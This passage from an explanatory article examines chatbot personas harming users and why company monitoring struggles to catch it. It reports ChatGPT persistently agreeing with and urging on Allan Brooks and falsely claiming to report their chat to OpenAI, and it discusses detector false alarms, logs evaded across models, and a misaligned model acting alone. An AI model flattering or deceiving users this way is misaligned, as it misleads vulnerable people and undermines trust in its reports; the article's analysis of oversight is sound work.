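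Users who recover can speak sooner and explain what the transcript leaves out. In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that threatened computer security. At its urging, he wrote to security experts and government agencies. After three weeks he asked Google's Gemini, which replied that the discovery was almost certainly not real. Brooks then gave his entire ChatGPT conversation to The New York Times.

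Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later examined Brooks's transcript. ChatGPT had told Brooks that it was reporting their conversation to OpenAI for review, which it had no ability to do. Adler also checked a sample of the chat with detection tools that OpenAI had helped develop. The tools flagged most of ChatGPT's replies for unwavering agreement with Brooks, which suggests that the company could have noticed the problem without waiting for him to complain.

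Brooks went on to help the Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson of Quebec started in 2025 after a chatbot contributed to a relative's breakdown. Such groups bring together former users and families who might otherwise think their experience was unique. By comparing chats, members could discover whether several of their personas had produced the same request. But members join because something went wrong, so their stories cannot show how common such experiences are.

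### What limits company monitoring?

Rare events are hard to find among more than a billion users. Suppose 3,600 ChatGPT users did something costly or illegal for a persona in a year, and a detector caught 90 per cent of them. If it also wrongly flagged one in 100,000 other users, there would be 3,240 real cases and about 12,000 false alarms, few enough for staff to check. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, there would be 1.2 million false alarms. A persona's request may also look harmless by itself, so a detector that checks one conversation at a time could miss a pattern across thousands.

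Better monitoring also means less privacy, and many people would reasonably object to strangers reading what they tell a companion. Companies that promise to delete chats quickly have less to search. Some users run freely downloadable models on their own computers, where no company keeps a log. Others move a persona from one company's model to another's, so each company has only part of the chat history. Logs also record what users say they did, which may differ from what they did.

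A company may not want to check its logs, especially if it gave the persona its instructions. Outsiders might then need a court order to see them. But an operation run on the company's instructions would have human accomplices, such as the engineers who wrote them, and any of these people could do what Meisner did. A misaligned model acting on its own might have no accomplices.

Even when a company finds something alarming, it still has to act. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account but did not tell the police.
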